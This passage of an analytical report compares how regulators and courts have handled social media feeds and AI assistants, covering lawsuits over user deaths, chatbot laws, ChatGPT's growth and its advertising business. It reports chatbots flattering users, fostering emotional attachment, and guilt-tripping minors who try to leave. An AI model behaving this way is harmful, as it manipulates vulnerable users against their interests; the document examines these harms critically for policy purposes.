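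Lawyers used the same approach against feeds. The states sued Meta over notifications, like counts and features that prolong use, which they could argue were Meta's own choices regardless of what users posted. Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families suing social media companies, also represented Garcia and helped bring seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025.

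Section 230 will probably be less of an obstacle to lawsuits over assistants than to lawsuits over feeds. It protects a website from liability for material that others provide, and an assistant writes its own answers. Courts have not yet settled whether it covers those answers, but developers have relied more on other defences.

The Raine family filed the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing among other things that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use. Later suits include one over Bowen Wan's death, filed too recently for a ruling.

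Like Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI made changes after they were sued that no court had ordered. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors 13 months after Garcia sued. The parental controls are optional, so they are not a correction by themselves. Character.AI's ban goes further than anything in Meta's settlement, but the company was much smaller and had less advertising revenue to lose. Neither company had to change the reward signals it used for adults.

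### Laws written for chatbots

New York's law, the first in America specifically on AI companions, took effect in November 2025. California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. A general assistant that remembers users and talks to them like a friend may well fall within the definition, but this is open to dispute.

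SB 243 requires companies to have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they aren't talking to a person. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

None of these duties changes what a developer optimizes. An earlier draft of the bill would have gone further by requiring operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people playing slot machines. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The remaining duties deal mainly with acute harm and with whether users know they are talking to a machine.

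Washington's HB 2225, enacted in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, comes closer to addressing the incentive to keep users engaged. It requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. These include prompting a child to come back for emotional support, praising the child excessively to foster attachment or prolong use, and acting hurt when the child tries to leave.

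Some of these techniques would be easy to prove. If a 15-year-old says goodnight and the chatbot answers that it will be lonely without him, the transcript is good evidence of a violation. Excessive praise would be harder to prove, because the law covers it only when its purpose is to build attachment. A developer could say that its model learned flattery from user ratings and that nobody intended it. If a court accepted this defence, the law would not cover the most likely cause of sycophancy, whereas rejecting it would give developers a strong reason to check their reward signals.

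The EU's AI Act has a broader ban, which also protects adults. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect, whether or not the developer intended it. The Act's explanatory text also mentions harms that accumulate over time, which is rare in laws on AI. The maximum fine is 7% of global turnover.

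Proof is again difficult. A regulator would have to show that the technique seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That might be possible for a chatbot that pressures a lonely man into paying for a subscription. A year of mild agreement with his business plans could cost him more, but the case would be much weaker.

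In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, which adds a duty for OpenAI to assess and reduce risks, at least for ChatGPT's search function. If the Commission treats answers to personal questions as part of that service, it could in time demand changes similar to those it has demanded of TikTok. For example, it could require OpenAI to give less weight to user approval.

Regulators can also use older laws. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy information, an age declaration and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. This was quick, but it concerned privacy and did not change the assistant's behaviour.

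### How the timing compares

To compare the two products from a similar starting point, the table measures time from when a leading product reached about 100 million users. That was August 2008 for Facebook and January 2023 for ChatGPT. The table includes only measures aimed at harm from the product's design, so it leaves out privacy cases such as Italy's. A dash means that no such step is known to have happened by early November 2026.

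| Step | Feeds | Years from mass use | Assistants | Years from mass use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prominent suit over harm to a user from the design | Early 2022 (Meta and Snap) | 13 | October 2024 (Character.AI), August 2025 (ChatGPT) | 1.8 and 2.6 |
| First specific law in force | August 2023 (DSA, largest platforms) | 15 | November 2025 (New York) | 2.8 |
| First binding change to any feature | August 2024 (TikTok Lite) | 16 | – | – |
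| First binding change to a main product | August 2026 (Meta) | 18 | – | – |
| Binding change to the default ranking or reward signal | – | – | – | – |

Assistants faced lawsuits and laws much sooner than feeds did. Counting from 2008 exaggerates the gap, because feeds were simpler then and fewer teenagers used them on phones. Instagram began ranking its feed by predicted interest in 2016. The first suit came about six years after that change and the settlement ten years after it, which is still slower than the suits and laws on assistants.

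A better comparison may start when evidence of harm became public. For feeds, that was arguably the 2021 disclosures, although critics had made similar claims for years. The first prominent suit followed within months, and the DSA, which the Commission had already proposed, took effect two years later. For assistants, Garcia's suit made the evidence widely known, and New York's law took effect 13 months later. On this measure, most of the improvement came before the legal process began, because people learned of serious harm from assistants sooner. Courts and legislators then worked only somewhat faster.

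That explanation is less encouraging for cumulative harm. The early cases against assistants involved deaths, and the families had transcripts. Slower harms may never produce a clear event to count from, so the 1.8 years in the table can't be used to estimate how long the people affected would wait.

The first suit over feeds was filed in early 2022, and Meta settled about 55 months later. If suits over assistants take as long, counting from October 2024, the first comparable order would come around May 2029. The law on defective design is better developed now, which could shorten the wait. But confidential settlements with individual families can end the strongest cases without changing the product, and an appeal over free speech could add years.

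### Learning from feeds, or copying what failed

One reading of the table is that regulators learned from feeds to start early. The reuse of lawyers and legal arguments supports this, as does the Commission's use for ChatGPT of the DSA, a law written with platforms in mind. But some of the early start has other causes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a teenager's death would have brought lawsuits even if nobody had sued Facebook.

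The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, argued in August 2026 that regulators are copying failed social media measures to regulate chatbots. If that is right, an early law may do harm, because legislators will think they have dealt with the problem and move on.

California's break reminders are a good example for ITIF's argument. Very few teenagers used Instagram's version when it was optional, and after Instagram turned it on by default, they could still swipe it away. A reminder every three hours seems even less likely to work on someone who regards the chatbot as a friend. It also does nothing about a session shorter than three hours in which the assistant encourages him to quit his job.

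The argument is weaker against rules that users can't dismiss. Under Meta's settlement, users need a parent's permission to lift the time limits, and nobody knows yet how well those limits will work. Washington's clause on manipulation has no close equivalent among the failed measures. The failure of optional tools supports binding rules on ranking and rewards at least as much as it supports leaving companies alone. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, calls the first TikTok case a massive test for the DSA. If the Commission wins that case, regulators will have a better model to copy.

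The two readings are compatible, since legislators can learn to act early without learning what to change. A fair test of each law is whether it regulates what the developer optimizes. SB 243 fails this test and HB 2225 partly passes, while the AI Act and the DSA could pass if regulators choose to use them that way. Regulation of feeds is one step ahead, because the Commission has named a specific ranking signal it wants TikTok to stop using. No regulator is known to have done the same for an assistant's reward signal.

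Adults also get less protection than minors. Nearly all of the specific protections in Meta's settlement are for minors, as are the strictest parts of the California and Washington laws. Putting minors first is politically easier and probably right, since children are less able to protect themselves. But most of the people in the flattery experiments were adults, and so was Bowen Wan. The main American remedy for an adult whose assistant agrees with him too readily is still to sue after something has gone badly wrong.

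## Usage and revenue data: how quickly the products become hard to change

A product can be popular without being entrenched. A billion people could use an assistant every week and still give it up easily, while a single clinic might be unable to book patients without one. Entrenchment depends on how much a user would lose by leaving and how long an organization would take to replace the product. A product is also hard to change if a correction would cost the company that makes it a large share of its revenue, even if every user could easily leave.

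### How fast people took them up

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022. Belli compares this with about nine months for TikTok, two and a half years for Instagram and just under five years for Facebook. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly app users in May 2026, three and a half years after launch, while TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took between five and eight years, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). ChatGPT therefore reached 100 million users 15 times as fast as Instagram, but reached a billion at most 2.3 times as fast.

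How quickly a product first gains users is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. Far more people were online in 2023 than in 2008, and ChatGPT was free to try. Happy Mag's *ChatGPT just hit 1 billion monthly users* (2026) points out that Meta's Threads reached 100 million sign-ups even faster than ChatGPT did, because Instagram users could join with one click. Hardly any of them can have depended on Threads by then.

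Weekly counts are a better guide to habit. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's published counts, which rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. ChatGPT added 400 million weekly users in eight months, then took about a year to add the next 400 million. In December 2026 OpenAI still gave the total as over 1.2 billion. The count includes people who use ChatGPT only once a week, so it is only an upper limit on how many could depend on it.

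When a product grows this much, a long delay in correcting a fault does more harm. Facebook took 33 months to stop rewarding angry reactions. If ChatGPT had launched with a fault that took as long to correct, the fault would have lasted until the product had about 700 million weekly users.

### What keeps people from leaving

Belli thinks network effects kept people on social media. Someone who quits Facebook on her own loses touch with her friends, even if the whole group would be happier elsewhere. The effect is weaker on TikTok, where most videos come from strangers. A user who leaves TikTok mainly loses a feed tailored to her tastes.

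Assistants have little network effect, since an answer is just as useful if none of the user's friends have the app. Stored memory is a more likely reason for users to stay with one assistant. A woman who has spent two years telling ChatGPT about her health, her job and her children would have to explain it all again if she switched to a rival.

She can avoid much of that work. EU data-protection law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have given a company. ChatGPT lets users download their chats, and Anthropic lets new users import a summary of what another assistant remembers about them. These tools reduce lock-in, but they can carry a flattering profile from one company's product to another's.

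Emotional attachment is harder to transfer to a rival product, because no rival offers the same personality. When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after protests, its users had been asking for that specific model, which no other company offered.

Other people never choose an assistant. Google can show Gemini to everyone who uses its search engine, which PYMNTS counts as an advantage over ChatGPT. Users who have not chosen a product are less likely to compare it with others, so the maker of a default assistant may lose few customers over a fault.

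Work creates a different kind of dependence. Half of American employees use AI in their jobs, according to a Gallup survey that Belli cites. That figure includes both an accountant who occasionally asks for help with an email and a programmer who could not meet her deadlines without an assistant, so it is weak evidence of how many jobs now depend on one.

### Whether people switch

Dissatisfied users can switch to another assistant, usually for free. Google counted a billion monthly Gemini users in August 2026, and Meta had claimed over a billion for Meta AI the previous autumn, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. These monthly counts are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones. PYMNTS found that 83% of AI users had tried ChatGPT, so about one in six had used only its rivals.

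None of these numbers measures how many people have moved from one assistant to another or use two at once. A billion Gemini users could be people who left ChatGPT, people who use both, or people who saw Gemini while searching for something else. Measuring switching directly would require tracking the same people over time.

The business market is better evidence about lock-in. By July 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, mainly because of its popularity with companies, according to PYMNTS's summary of a report by The Information. Some of its revenue was probably new spending rather than money taken from OpenAI. But Anthropic could hardly have overtaken OpenAI so soon if most firms had been locked in to the early leader.

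Users' ability to switch easily between assistants is evidence against entrenchment, but it does not always help correction. ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025 after a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition, and the product approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than the model it replaced. Nobody has separated the effect of the backlash from that of competition, and users had other complaints about GPT-5. Still, a developer could conclude from these figures that reducing flattery is risky when users can easily switch to a friendlier rival.

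### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

Feeds have depended on advertising for most of their history, and ads bring in nearly all of Meta's revenue. OpenAI started with subscriptions and sales to businesses, and in May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort". In January 2026 the company announced that it would show ads to adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, its cheapest subscription (The Hacker News, *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults*, 2026). Altman said this was because many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay.

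The programme then grew quickly. 24 Канал's *Реклама в ChatGPT вже приносить OpenAI мільярд доларів у річному вимірі* describes the expansion into Europe in August. The later figures come from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and from Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*.

| Date in 2026 | Countries with ads | State of the programme |
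|---|---|---|
| February | 1 | Test begins in the United States |
| Early August | 35 | 31 European countries added |
| 31 August | Over 40 | Revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year |
| 21 October | 89 | Over 100,000 advertisers so far |

Under OpenAI's rules, these ads carry a label, appear below the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers cannot see conversations. OpenAI shows no ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and ads may not appear near health, mental health or politics. OpenAI also says that it does not optimize for time spent and puts users' trust before revenue, according to BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI outlines ad testing plans for ChatGPT free and Go tiers*.

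Keeping ads out of conversations about mental health matters more for correction than labeling them does. As long as that exclusion holds, OpenAI earns nothing directly from ads in a conversation with someone who is lonely or delusional, although the same person may see ads when they return for help choosing a sofa. The promise about time spent is narrow, because a developer could keep it and still select models for return visits or user ratings.

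OpenAI's account of how it chooses ads has varied. In January OpenAI cited the current conversation. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) quotes text from February that adds past chats and past interactions with ads. At the end of August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI used the current topic and not past chats or memories. This latest version is the most restrained of the three, but the differences may come from users' settings or from rules in different countries.

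Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026) describes a conflict between OpenAI's ads and its June 2025 privacy policy, which said the company did not process personal data for targeted advertising. That policy predates the ads, and matching an ad to the topic on the screen is arguably not targeting in the legal sense. The newspaper's stronger objection is that when OpenAI announced the ads, nobody outside the company had verified its promises about them.

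Zoë Hitzig, an economist and former OpenAI researcher, resigned as the test began and explained why in a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026). She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because advertising would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She did not consider advertising wrong in itself. Facebook had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but those promises eroded. Hitzig thought the danger was greater with ChatGPT, because people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, assuming it had no other agenda. One alternative she proposed was to charge businesses more and use the money to subsidize free access.

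Events since then fit part of her argument. As Battelle pointed out, OpenAI reserved the right from the start to add new ad formats and ways of selling ads. In October it introduced a visual format and more tools for measuring whether ads work, as described in its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). It also plans to let businesses interact with users in "more native ways", which could blur the line between an ad and an answer. But in late August OpenAI still said that ads were separate from answers and did not influence them. Less than a year has passed, which is too short to test her prediction, since Facebook kept its votes for about three years.

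Poor ad results could push OpenAI to loosen the limits sooner. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining about the ads' performance days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure. OpenAI could respond by matching ads to topics better, or by using more of what it knows about each person.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads. It argued that ads reward a developer when users spend more time and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be short. It also attacked the idea of ads in AI in its first Super Bowl campaign, Mint reports. Forgoing ads costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has far fewer free users to support. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing the policy and said it would explain why if it did.

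### How revenue changes the cost of a correction

Suppose a developer made its assistant less flattering, and as a result 2% of users left and the rest sent 10% fewer messages (these numbers are invented). How much revenue the developer immediately lost would depend on who pays and for what.

| Source of revenue | Immediate loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ads below answers | 11.8% | Fewer users and fewer answers each (0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882) |
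| Fees per use | 11.8% | Same |
| Monthly subscriptions | 2% | People who stay pay the same price |
| Fixed-price business contracts | 0% | No change until renewal |

A company that earned 4% of its revenue from ads, 50% from subscriptions and 46% from fixed contracts would lose about 1.5% of its revenue. One that earned all its revenue from ads would lose 11.8%. The first company would also spend less on computing, because its remaining customers would send fewer messages for the same fee.

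OpenAI is much closer to the first company. Business customers provided 40% of its revenue in mid-2026, and it expected that share to reach 50% by the end of the year. Ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or 4% of the $25 billion that PYMNTS gives as OpenAI's 2026 revenue forecast. Other reports put revenue higher, which would make the share smaller. With a billion weekly users, ad revenue was roughly a dollar per user a year, while a Go subscriber pays $96. The average was higher among people who saw ads, since ads had reached only some countries by then.

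At the other extreme, a correction could be very expensive for Meta. In the 2020 experiment, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. If revenue fell in proportion, switching to them would cost Meta between $20 billion and $40 billion a year, based on its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. This is far more than the yearly cost of its settlement with the American states. Revenue may not follow time spent so closely, and most corrections are much milder than removing the ranking. Still, the comparison helps explain why courts have changed how long teenagers may use the feed before changing how it ranks posts.

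The conflict of interest that Lange describes remains under subscriptions, because a developer loses revenue when it upsets people enough that they cancel. OpenAI now has over 100 million paying users, counting both consumers and business seats, or about 8% of its weekly users. It also wants free users to subscribe, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors will watch the number of weekly users whether or not each one brings in money. A developer without ads therefore loses less from a correction that shortens conversations, but still has reason to avoid one that drives people away.

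### The 0.2% who choose another feed

Platforms can also leave correction to users. The DSA requires the largest ones to offer a feed that does not use personal data to predict what someone wants. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026).

The number comes from an unnamed Commission official speaking about the "rabbit hole" findings against TikTok. Világgazdaság took its account from Politico and gives no period or method for the figure. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), a detailed report of the Commission's briefing, does not mention it. The official may well have been using TikTok's own data, since the Commission had obtained internal documents, but the figure remains a spoken claim until someone publishes the calculation.

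If the figure is roughly right, the option has corrected almost nothing, because 99.8% of users still get the personalized feed. That doesn't mean they all prefer it. Some will not know that an alternative exists. Others may want videos chosen for them but not based on viewing time, and a feed without any profiling doesn't offer that.

The design of the choice also makes a large difference to take-up. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed whenever they closed the app, even if they had chosen the non-profiled one. TRT World's *Dutch court orders Meta to let users opt out of algorithmic timelines* reports that the court called this a prohibited "dark pattern" and ordered Meta to offer a simple, lasting choice. An appeals court upheld the order in March 2026, and Meta complied while continuing to contest it, according to CNA's *Dutch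 court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. The case concerned Meta, not TikTok, but it shows how a company can keep take-up low without removing the option.

About a quarter of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were already using the chronological feed. The share on TikTok would probably be lower even if the choice were equally visible, because the people in the study were active users who had agreed to take part for pay, and Twitter had been chronological for years. Still, the gap between 25% and 0.2% is far too large to treat either number as a fixed level of demand.

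Martin reports that, according to the Commission, tapping "not interested" in TikTok's personalized feed stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. A teenager who has tried both may reasonably conclude that settings are useless. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would instead change the default by forbidding platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

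Defaults probably matter as much for assistants as they do for social media feeds. If people changed this setting as rarely as they change feed settings, a developer that made the default less agreeable would protect nearly everyone, even if it left flattery as an option.

### Consumers and organizations

Most consumers are not yet tied to one assistant. They can open a rival in another tab, take their chats with them, and leave without losing touch with friends. ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from it in February 2026, and 1.2 billion by the autumn. That growth would have been unlikely if most people had depended on one model's personality.

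A minority of users do seem to depend on an AI assistant. If 0.15% of weekly users still show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, they now number 1.8 million. A developer may have to phase in a correction for these users and offer them help, but that is a weak reason to leave the default unchanged for everyone else.

Organizations vary more in how easily they can switch. A law firm whose staff use an assistant to polish letters could change supplier in a week. An insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around one model and tested hundreds of instructions on it might need a year, and it could object even to an improved version if that version handled claims differently. Such heavy dependence is probably the exception for now, since OpenAI had only about 9 million paying business users in February 2026 and companies were still moving large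 sums between suppliers that summer. But business use is growing as a share of OpenAI's revenue, and work rebuilt around an assistant will be harder to change back than a consumer's habit.

Business customers also have more power to demand a correction, because they negotiate contracts and compare suppliers. But they have less reason to complain about an assistant that praises their employees' ideas, and changing suppliers would not help if every supplier's model did the same. If an organization can switch assistants but cannot work without one, a fault that all assistants share is as hard to escape as if only one company sold them.
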